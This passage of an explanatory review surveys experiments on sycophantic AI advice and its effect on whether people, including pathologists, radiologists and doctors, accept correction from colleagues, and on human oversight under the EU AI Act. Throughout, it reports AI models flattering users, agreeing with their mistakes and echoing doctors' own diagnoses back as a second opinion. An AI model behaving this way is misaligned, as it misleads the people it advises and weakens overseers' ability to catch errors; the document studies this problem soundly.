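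In the third study, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally discuss it with. They were then randomly assigned to talk to either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Afterwards, the sycophantic group felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough, and expected to have to work harder to make their confidant understand. The fourth study was the three-week one introduced in the first section, in which each person who used an AI had 12 conversations. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do some harm.

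The table compares the sycophantic AI with the neutral one. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic AI |
|---|---|
| Felt they had talked about the problem enough | 0.26 higher |
| Expected effort to be understood by the confidant | 0.18 higher |
| Preference for close others over AI as a source of advice | 0.19 lower |
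| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (−0.03) |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (0.01) |

These effects are small. If we picked one person at random from each group, there would be about a 57% chance that the one who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had talked enough. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. After three weeks, people in the sycophantic group still slightly preferred to go to friends and family for advice.

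Because the researchers randomly assigned the AI, selection can't explain these differences. They are the clearest sign so far that agreement itself can make people less inclined to seek another view. Even someone who doesn't fear criticism may not raise a problem with her sister, who would have objected, because she feels she has already talked it through.

But the third study measured only expectations, because nobody in it went on to have the conversation with their confidant. People in the three-week study spent as much time with others as before, though they may have talked about different things. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other party in a conflict more or consider that party's perspective less.

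### People choose the AI that agrees

To test selection directly, the fifth study gave 500 people short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabeled and in random order, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the agreeable AI said that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Its advice mostly wasn't the reason, since they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice the most objective. Someone can therefore end up with an agreeable advisor without deciding to look for agreement, so the label "opinion-shopping" is a little unfair, although the result would be much the same.

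The five studies support both explanations, since people prefer an agreeing AI and an agreeing AI also changes them slightly. The studies don't show whether the people who like agreement most are more or less affected by it than others, because the researchers let one group choose an AI and assigned one to the others.

Some evidence suggests that the effects aren't limited to an unusual minority. In the three-week study, they were not significantly larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. But the researchers didn't report a test for people who already disliked criticism, the group that matters most here. Also, a study that can barely detect a small average effect will usually miss differences between groups.

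### Comfort in asking experts

People may also become less comfortable asking experts even when a chatbot hasn't been told to agree with them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days. One group used a model with no information about them, another used one with access to their earlier conversations, and a third used one with a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in.

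In the first two groups, people became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose model had the questionnaire summary did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. They ended up 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation. The difference for friends was similar but not quite statistically significant.

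Every group used an AI, so the study can't show that AI use caused the fall. People may have answered differently the second time because they had spent a week thinking about difficult relationships. The difference between the groups is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to a model, but the reason for it is unclear. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model with a lot of information about its user feels more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a person. If so, we might expect people to feel less close to it, but closeness did not differ between the groups. Personalisation also had no significant effect on how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the AI or how much they regretted sharing information.

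Comfort is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. A person can feel slightly awkward about asking a specialist and still make the appointment, particularly if she is ill enough. The risk may be larger for decisions that nobody expects her to consult anyone about, such as leaving a job or cutting off a relative. At work, people have less freedom to avoid objections, because an employer often decides which AI they use and who checks the result.

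## Whether professionals and reviewers are affected too

Doctors and other professionals have years of training and are accountable for their mistakes. If either protects them from an AI that confirms their errors, experiments on students and the public overstate the danger in professional settings. Studies of professionals suggest that they still give too much credit to an AI that shares their mistakes, though they don't defer to it blindly.

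### When the AI shares a pathologist's mistake

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if a sample contains too few tumour cells. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye, and they often disagree.

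Participants first judged the images alone. Two weeks later they judged them again with an estimate from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues then examined cases in which a participant was wrong by more than five percentage points both before and after seeing the AI's figure. When the AI had made a similar mistake in the same direction, its figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, compared with 0.25 for the participant's own first estimate. When the AI's figure was more than 15 points from the participant's, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's figure and 0.47 for the participant's first estimate. Average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 when the AI had made a similar mistake and 3.24 when its figure was more than 15 points away.

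The way the researchers selected cases probably exaggerates the difference in weights. Suppose the true figure is 40%, a pathologist first says 60%, and the AI says 41%. If she moves to 42%, she drops out of the comparison because she is no longer wrong by more than five points, but if she moves only to 58%, she is still included. The analysis therefore excludes many people who accepted a good correction from the AI, which makes contradicting advice look less influential than it was. The gap in confidence could also reflect the images, since people and AI are more likely to agree on images that look straightforward.

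Participants in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied on the AI more under time pressure, giving it an average weight of 0.55 with a countdown and 0.49 without one. The link between how close the AI's estimate was to a participant's first estimate and how close it was to the final one also weakened under time pressure, from 0.65 to 0.56, which the researchers interpret as less confirmation bias. They had expected hurried experts to cling more to their first opinions.

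These may be the same result. Someone who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI ends up 0.65 points further from it for every extra point of initial distance. If she moves 44% of the way, the figure is 0.56. Hurried pathologists may simply have followed the AI more, whether or not it agreed with them. If so, a person correcting a busy expert would find her less attached to her own first view but more attached to the AI's.

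Professionals and AI often seem to make the same mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Two-thirds of all errors were cases where the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis. Almost none of the professionals revised their diagnosis in those cases, but they had been given no reason to.

Doctors and AI can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors gave a diagnosis that matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 40.4% of consultations where they had not seen that suggestion. The figure was 56.9% when they had seen it, but the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors and AI share this many errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that a diagnosis is correct than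 it appears.

### Radiologists who discount the AI but count the X-ray twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists used an AI that estimates the probability of various chest conditions from an X-ray. They measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

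When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%. They improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own reading. In simplified form, their model is:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

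A perfect reasoner would use 1 for both weights and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also showed a form of correlation neglect, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray.

An example shows how these two errors can both occur, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist reads a patient's X-ray and estimates a 50% chance of the condition, while the AI estimates 40%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is strong evidence for the condition, because it implies odds six times as high as the average patient's. But the AI based its estimate on the same shadow the radiologist saw, and its estimate was lower than hers. If 40% of patients with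 this pair of estimates have the condition, she should lower hers to 40%.

A radiologist who treats the AI as independent raises her estimate instead. Giving the AI full weight would raise it to 86%, but she gives it a weight of only 0.26 and reaches 61%. Because she misinterprets the prediction, training her simply to trust the AI more would make her estimate worse.

Underweighting alone can't explain why uncertain predictions did harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Correlation neglect can make her move in the wrong direction.

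### What the two errors predict when a colleague objects

No colleague objected in this experiment, but the model gives a rough estimate of what would happen if one did. Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure of a diagnosis, and the AI agrees. Taken alone, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by eight, but it is based only on what she had already seen, so it should leave her odds unchanged. A colleague then objects, which should divide her odds by four. The table rounds the weight on her own reading up to 1 and assumes she gives the colleague full weight.

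| How she treats the AI's agreement | Belief after the AI agrees | Belief after the colleague objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sees that it adds nothing | 80% | 50% |
| Treats it as independent, with a weight of 0.26 | 87% | 63% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 97% | 89% |

Correlation neglect makes her harder to correct, but underweighting the AI limits the effect. With the weight Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the AI's agreement leaves her 13 points more confident than she should be, compared with 39 at full weight.

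Underweighting could cause a bigger problem if radiologists also underweight their colleagues' opinions. If she gave her colleague a weight of only 0.26 too, then after the objection she would still be 74% sure without any AI and 83% sure with it. Most of her resistance would then come from discounting her colleague, and only a little from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure how radiologists weigh a colleague's opinion, so we don't know whether they discount it this heavily.

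A colleague's objection is especially valuable if it draws on something the X-ray doesn't show, such as the patient having had no cough, rather than on a different reading of the same image. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4%.

### Whether experience, money or high stakes help

Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the bonus did not significantly change the effect of AI. They also cite later analyses in which experience did not reliably predict how much a radiologist gained from AI, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. Knowing their own error rate may therefore protect radiologists better than experience does.

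Keeping the AI's results on file doesn't obviously help either. In a small pilot, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), the researchers made an AI wrongly report four abnormal chest X-rays as normal. Radiologists missed the abnormality 2.7% of the time without AI, 33.0% when the AI's result was kept on file, and 26.7% when it was deleted. The margins of error for the last two figures overlap widely.

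*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own view. When the AI flagged a finding that was not critical, 76% of those who saw its results immediately reported the finding, compared with 65% of those who had judged first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder when a mistake would be serious. However, the researchers decided on this comparison after seeing the main results, and no dog's treatment depended on the answers.

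Expertise may make people less willing to accept being contradicted. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that differed from their judgement. That scepticism may be justified when the expert is right, but experts could also be sceptical of a colleague who objects.

### When a peer contradicts the AI

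All these studies measure how professionals respond to an AI, but in none of them does a human object after the AI has agreed with the professional. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) came closer by letting a person contradict the AI, though its participants were online crowd workers doing a simple task.

In the first of three experiments, 428 people read 20 film reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. Everyone saw the recommendations of an AI that was right on 15 of the 20. Three of the four groups also saw answers that other workers had given without seeing the AI's. The researchers chose these workers so that they agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

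The published regression results imply the following rates for a typical participant and review. The ranges cover the three groups with peers.

| | Followed the AI with no peer | Followed it when the peer agreed | Followed it when the peer disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 87% | 83–84% | 67–73% |
| AI was wrong | 79% | 64–71% | 49–59% |

A peer's disagreement therefore had a large effect. It kept many people from accepting the AI's mistakes, but it also led some to reject good advice, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. People reduced their reliance on the AI somewhat more when it was wrong, so they seem to have been partly able to tell which objections were sound.

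A peer's agreement, by contrast, did not make people follow the AI more. When the AI was wrong, people followed it less even if the peer agreed with it. Perhaps seeing any second answer prompted them to read the review more carefully.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers attributed the same second opinions to either a peer or another AI, and the label did not significantly change how much people relied on the first AI. This resembles Cheng and colleagues' result for personal advice. If the same is true at work, a colleague's objection carries no more weight than an AI's just because it comes from a human, though an anonymous crowd worker has much less authority than a senior doctor.

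The third experiment let 336 people decide when to see a peer's answer. Those who asked at least once relied less on the AI when it was wrong and did not reject more of its good advice. This was true only in the group whose peers mostly agreed with the AI. This comparison is less reliable than the others because people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't.

Human dissent can therefore reduce the influence of AI advice. But participants saw the AI's answer and the peer's at the same time, without first recording a judgement of their own, so the AI had no judgement to validate. Lu and colleagues did not ask for one because workers who label text usually see the AI's recommendation first. To test whether the AI's agreement weakens a human objection, the researchers could have asked for a judgement first, then shown the AI's answer, and then the peer's.

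Later work on second opinions has turned to panels of AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants became more accurate when four out of five AIs agreed, but a near-even split left them too uncertain to benefit. No published study seems to have repeated Lu and colleagues' experiment with a language model giving the advice and a person objecting to it.

### Doctors who have a language model's sources in front of them

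Language models can also give reasons and cite sources, which makes them more persuasive than a bare label. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

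In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. When doctors thought none of the sources supported the model, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors' opinions of the sources were not randomly assigned. A doctor who had already begun to doubt her answer might have been more willing to think a source supported the model.

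The figures on shared mistakes bear more directly on human correction. Doctors were wrong at first in 215 cases, and the model was right in 171 of these. Doctors corrected themselves in 110 of those 171 cases and in none of the other 44, where the model was wrong too. The model may sometimes have given a different wrong answer, so these 44 may not all be cases of false confirmation. But the doctors had no other source of correction. A colleague's objection would have mattered most in these cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not include one.

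### Whether the AI should answer first

If an AI's agreement is a problem, asking professionals to commit to an answer before they consult the AI could help, because they would form an independent view, or hurt, because they would give the AI a view to endorse.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. Doctors diagnosed written cases and proposed next steps. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first, using conventional resources such as medical websites, scored 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. Some of the second group's gain could have come from looking at the case again.

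The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. When only the final diagnosis and next steps were scored, doctors who consulted the AI first did 8.9 points better, a statistically significant difference. The trial therefore gives some reason to consult the AI first, but the evidence is not conclusive.

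Order had a clearer effect on the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first and 3% when the AI did. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but it could see the doctor's answers. A doctor who goes first may therefore get her own ideas back as a second opinion. Nearly all the doctors in both groups said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their lists of diagnoses.

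In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who judged cases before seeing the AI's results changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Those who saw the AI's results immediately were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. One way to address this is to give the AI the case without the professional's answer and compare the two answers afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a related approach, independent voting.

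### Colleagues who never get the chance to object

The order also affected whether radiologists wanted to consult anyone else. Fogliato and colleagues asked them to mark findings they would want a colleague's opinion on. Those who saw the AI's results from the start marked more findings when they disagreed with the AI, and fewer when they agreed, than those who saw them later. A radiologist who makes the same mistake as the AI may therefore be less likely to consult a colleague who could catch it. The evidence is thin, because each group marked only about 1% of findings.

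A study of doctors treating wrist injuries, *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, found a similar pattern. Doctors with AI chose to consult a senior colleague in 11% of cases, compared with 21% for doctors without it, though this difference could easily be chance. They also ordered half as many additional CT scans, a statistically significant difference. Their diagnoses were, if anything, more accurate, so most of the skipped consultations may have been unnecessary, but average accuracy can't show whether the doctors also skipped the few that mattered.

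Some workplaces require a second person to check the result, but that person may not object either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the second radiologist to read each mammogram corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those about small deposits, and 21% of those about benign masses. Reviewers have good reason to hesitate before dismissing a mass that could be cancer. But if both radiologists rely on the same AI, its mistake can reassure one of them and keep the other from objecting.

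## What this means for human oversight of AI-assisted decisions

Many organisations rely on overseers who have the task and authority to check, change or stop decisions people make with AI help. An AI's agreement with the decision-maker could weaken this oversight in two ways.

The first risk is that the decision-maker resists the overseer. Suppose a caseworker refuses a benefit claim, an AI agrees with her, and her supervisor then says the refusal was wrong. If she counts the AI as an independent second opinion, she may feel that the supervisor is outvoted.

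The second risk is that the overseer resists correction from colleagues. The supervisor may ask a chatbot whether his objection is sound, hear that it is, and then dismiss a colleague who points out that the caseworker followed the rules.

Reducing one risk can increase the other. Giving the supervisor more power solves the problem of a stubborn caseworker, but it also makes the supervisor's own mistakes more serious, because he may be the last person to look at the claim.

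### Overriding and advising

The research on advice-taking matters most where overseers can only advise, because they have to change the caseworker's mind. A supervisor who can override the caseworker can grant a claim even if she still thinks he is wrong, so the weight she gives his opinion doesn't affect that claim.

Overseers can override only the decisions that reach them. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) studies a baseball rule under which players can challenge an umpire's call and an automated system then makes the final ruling. Here the machine overrides the human, but as with human oversight, a wrong call stands if nobody challenges it. If an AI's agreement makes the caseworker too confident to refer a doubtful claim, her supervisor has no chance to overrule her. And if he overrules her without convincing her, she may make the same mistake again.

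### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such output, which the law calls automation bias
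- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law adopted that July postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems covered by Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products that EU safety law already regulates.

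The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made these changes, gives late technical standards as one reason for them. It also softens a separate training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

Article 14 is mainly useful to an overseer who disagrees with the system. If the AI has agreed with her mistaken judgment, she sees nothing to override, and the article has no guidance on how to respond to a colleague who objects. It also covers only high-risk systems, so it may not apply to a general chatbot that she consults on her own initiative.

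The article requires a second person only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Both people may already know what the system concluded, so its mistake could mislead them both even though they check separately.

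### A thousand decisions

The harm from discounting an overseer depends on how often the overseer is right. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, 100 are wrong. A reviewer objects to 60 of the wrong decisions and, mistakenly, to 45 of the 900 right ones. If the decision-makers accept 80% of her valid objections and 80% of her mistaken ones, they fix 48 errors and introduce 36, for a net gain of 12. If an AI's agreement with their decisions makes them more stubborn and they accept only 60% of each, they fix 36 and introduce 27, for a net gain of 9.

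The extra stubbornness reduces the number of correct decisions by only three because this reviewer's objections are wrong almost as often as they are right. The table shows how that loss changes with the number of right decisions she objects to.

| Objections to wrong decisions | Objections to right decisions | Net gain if people accept 80% | Net gain if people accept 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
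| 60 | 45 | 12 | 9 |
| 60 | 90 | −24 | −18 |

Discounting a reviewer's objections can mean losing good corrections, but it also limits the damage a poor reviewer can do. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors still does more harm than good if she objects to more than 6.7% of the right decisions. This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If missing a tumour is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, a reviewer who raises many false alarms may still be worth having.

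If the original reviewer could override people, all her objections would take effect, and the net gain would be 15. Decision-makers who can tell sound objections from mistaken ones would do better. If they accepted 80% of her sound objections and 40% of her mistaken ones, they would fix 48 errors and introduce 18, for a net gain of 30, while accepting only 63% of her objections overall. An organisation that judged people by how often they accept correction would rate them below colleagues who accept 80% of both sound and mistaken objections and gain only 12.

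An AI's agreement with a decision can raise or lower the net gain from human review. Suppose people accept 80% of objections when the AI has not endorsed their decision and 60% when it has. If the AI endorses 90% of right decisions and 51% of wrong ones, the net gain rises from 12 to about 14, because people reject about eight more mistaken objections but only about six more sound ones. If it endorses 90% of both, the net gain falls to about 9. With the best reviewer in the table, even the first AI lowers the net gain, from 40 to about 36. These figures assume that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's.

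Researchers therefore need to score people's responses to good and bad advice separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends for AI advice. In one of its three studies, on visual puzzles, adding an explanation to the AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. In another, on questions from an American law school admission test, explanations helped people follow correct answers and recover from wrong ones.

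AI can also make the reviewer more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded, checking whether each request met the legal requirements. For one major category of error, an AI assistant that supplied citations raised both the share of invalid cases they rejected and the share of valid cases they accepted by 9 percentage points. A reviewer who improved on both measures would deserve more deference, even though she used AI.

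### Recording human judgements first

Researchers have tested several remedies, but none on people who heard a human objection after an AI had agreed with them. Most of the studies measured accuracy or reliance on AI, and only the research on feedback included a human who disagreed.

One simple remedy is to record what people think before anyone sees the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why this could matter. It examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the cases where an organisation would most want a person's judgement. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped them on the 46 questions the model got right. It produced no meaningful gain on the 76 questions the model got wrong, and people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

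Some of these people would have made the same mistakes alone. If an organisation records what they thought before they consulted the AI, it can tell which mistakes came from the AI. The record also shows whether a reviewer who agrees with the AI had already reached the same conclusion.

Answering first did not improve doctors' scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it. A record of first answers is likely to be more useful if someone else settles the disagreements it reveals.

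### Letting a third person break the tie

*Beyond AI advice* evaluates a procedure of this kind. A person and an AI each judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person breaks the tie, also without the AI's advice.

The researchers tested the procedure on 10 existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They combined people's unaided answers with the AI's by computer, then compared the accuracy of the combined answers with that of people who saw the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. The procedure was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data.

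The table applies the published averages to 1,000 cases. The AI correctly contradicts the first person in 210 of them and wrongly contradicts the first person in 130.

| Who settles the disagreement | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 71 | 26 | 45 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 149 | 69 | 80 |

The people who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, which protected them from the AI's mistakes, but they also missed many of its corrections. The tie-breakers accepted more of its mistakes but did better overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

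The study measured accuracy and reliance on AI, not acceptance of human correction. It is still relevant to the stubborn caseworker, because under this procedure the AI and a second person can outvote her, so nobody has to persuade her.

The procedure does not catch mistakes that the first person and the AI both make. When there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are wrong, so no one else reviews the case. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, this will happen in 4% of cases. If the AI is wrong in half of the cases that the person gets wrong, it will happen in 10%. An organisation could look for such errors by also sending a random sample of the agreed cases to a second person.

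Tie-breakers also take time. In the datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed one, and pairing people with a tie-breaker from the least accurate third produced worse results than giving them the AI's advice. Senior staff would therefore be a sensible choice for this role. But nobody has yet shown that real tie-breakers, who would know a case was disputed, would judge it as well as people who thought it was ordinary.

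### Feedback on who has been right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, feedback helped people tell good AI assistants from bad ones, but the third experiment also shows a drawback. About 200 students discussed five questions with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant consistently argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident about.

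The table shows how many students gave up that correct answer.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad assistant, but those with the good one became more likely to go along with its first mistake. They had learned how often it was right, but couldn't tell from that when it was wrong.

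To judge an AI's agreement, an overseer needs to know how often it agrees with people who are wrong. She would not learn this from its overall accuracy.

The fourth experiment measured how people respond to a human who disagrees with them, though no AI had systematically validated them first. Everyone got feedback, and the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. If this also happens at work, an AI may gain influence from a good record while an equally reliable supervisor gains very little.

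However, people distinguished between good and bad human objections. They accepted 65% of objections when the human argued for the right answer and 33% when the human argued for the wrong one. For the AI, the figures were 78% and 63%. If the reviewer objects to 60 wrong decisions and 45 right ones, the human acceptance rates give a net gain of about 24 correct decisions. The AI rates give a net gain of about 18, even though people accepted more of the AI's objections.

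The difference between the human and the AI in this respect was not statistically significant. The human advisors were also ordinary participants defending answers the researchers had assigned them, and about half of the people they advised mistook them for an AI. A supervisor people know might have more influence.

### Training users and changing the model

Across these four experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, so overseers might benefit from learning to recognise it. Labelling advice as AI-written is probably not enough, since it did not significantly reduce the effect of sycophancy in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

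In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested training with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the rankings with GPT-4o and then revised them. Mistakes in the first rankings affected GPT-4o's advice. It recommended one more wrong item for roughly every four additional wrong items in those rankings.

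Halfway through, one group learned general techniques for writing prompts. The other learned techniques for reducing sycophancy, such as leaving out their own assumptions and asking for criticism and evidence. After this training, the assistant became much less likely to repeat a wrong item at the same place in the ranking. But it carried over participants' errors about as often as before, and the participants' final rankings were not significantly more accurate.

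Both groups had also watched a video warning them about sycophancy, so the experiment can't show whether a warning is better than none. With 60 people, it could easily have missed a useful improvement. Still, it gives little reason to think that awareness of the problem, which Article 14 calls for, will be enough. Koyuturk and colleagues did not test how participants responded to a human who disagreed with them.

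An organisation could instead choose a less sycophantic model or instruct the model differently. Naveed and Fain found that instructing the model to put accuracy first reduced the share of replies that accepted the user's assumptions without question from about 50% to 20%. People's confidence dropped after 13.9% of policy discussions with this version, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary model. That drop might make people more willing to listen to a colleague, but the topics had no right answers, so it is unclear whether they had been overconfident.

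People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary model for both trustworthiness (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5) and satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41). An employer who chose an AI based on staff preference might therefore pick the one that was worse at correcting them. In a second study, 198 people used the different versions to improve emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly, although such simple emails may not have been a demanding test. People may have rated the accuracy-first version lower because of its tone and not its disagreement, since the instructions changed both.

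### When a clinician and an AI disagree

Hospitals also need to decide what to do when a doctor and an AI disagree. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three proposals.

| Proposal | Main argument for it | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the AI | It may be as accurate as the doctor, or more accurate | Claims about its accuracy are often inflated, and it may lack information that the doctor gets from the patient |
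| Overrule the AI | A human stays in control and responsible | Guidelines rarely specify when to overrule it, and the doctor may ignore a useful warning |
| Ask another doctor | Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility | The delay can harm the patient, and the second doctor may add a third opinion |

Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who considers only the evidence should follow a superior AI, though they worried about the effect on patient-centred care. Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that doctors should have to consult a colleague when an AI contradicts their diagnosis. The second proposal comes mostly from laws and professional guidelines. Article 14 is a slightly unfair example, because it lets people overrule an AI but doesn't require them to do so whenever they disagree.

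Overruling a machine can be a mistake. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, in which five people suffered serious injuries after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

In the main hypothetical example Pozzi and colleagues use, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. After considering the AI's recommendation, the doctor might choose a short course of the drug, which neither had suggested. They conclude that no standard procedure would suit every disagreement, and that disagreement can be useful by prompting doctors to reconsider a diagnosis, repeat a test or collect more evidence.

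They are probably right about treatments, where several choices can be defensible and time may be short. For a yes-or-no question with a definite answer, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous, the results in *Beyond AI advice* are a good reason to make a third opinion the default. The second doctor should preferably judge the case before hearing the first doctor's reasons, because discussing it earlier could lead both to the same mistake.

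All three proposals apply only when the doctor and the AI disagree. Pozzi and colleagues object that agreement can also be a problem, because it may be false confirmation. Another doctor may then be the only one to object. If the AI saw the first doctor's diagnosis before endorsing it, the hospital shouldn't count its agreement as a second opinion. It would be safer to give the two doctors' opinions equal weight and, if there is time, ask a third doctor who has seen neither their opinions nor the AI's answer.
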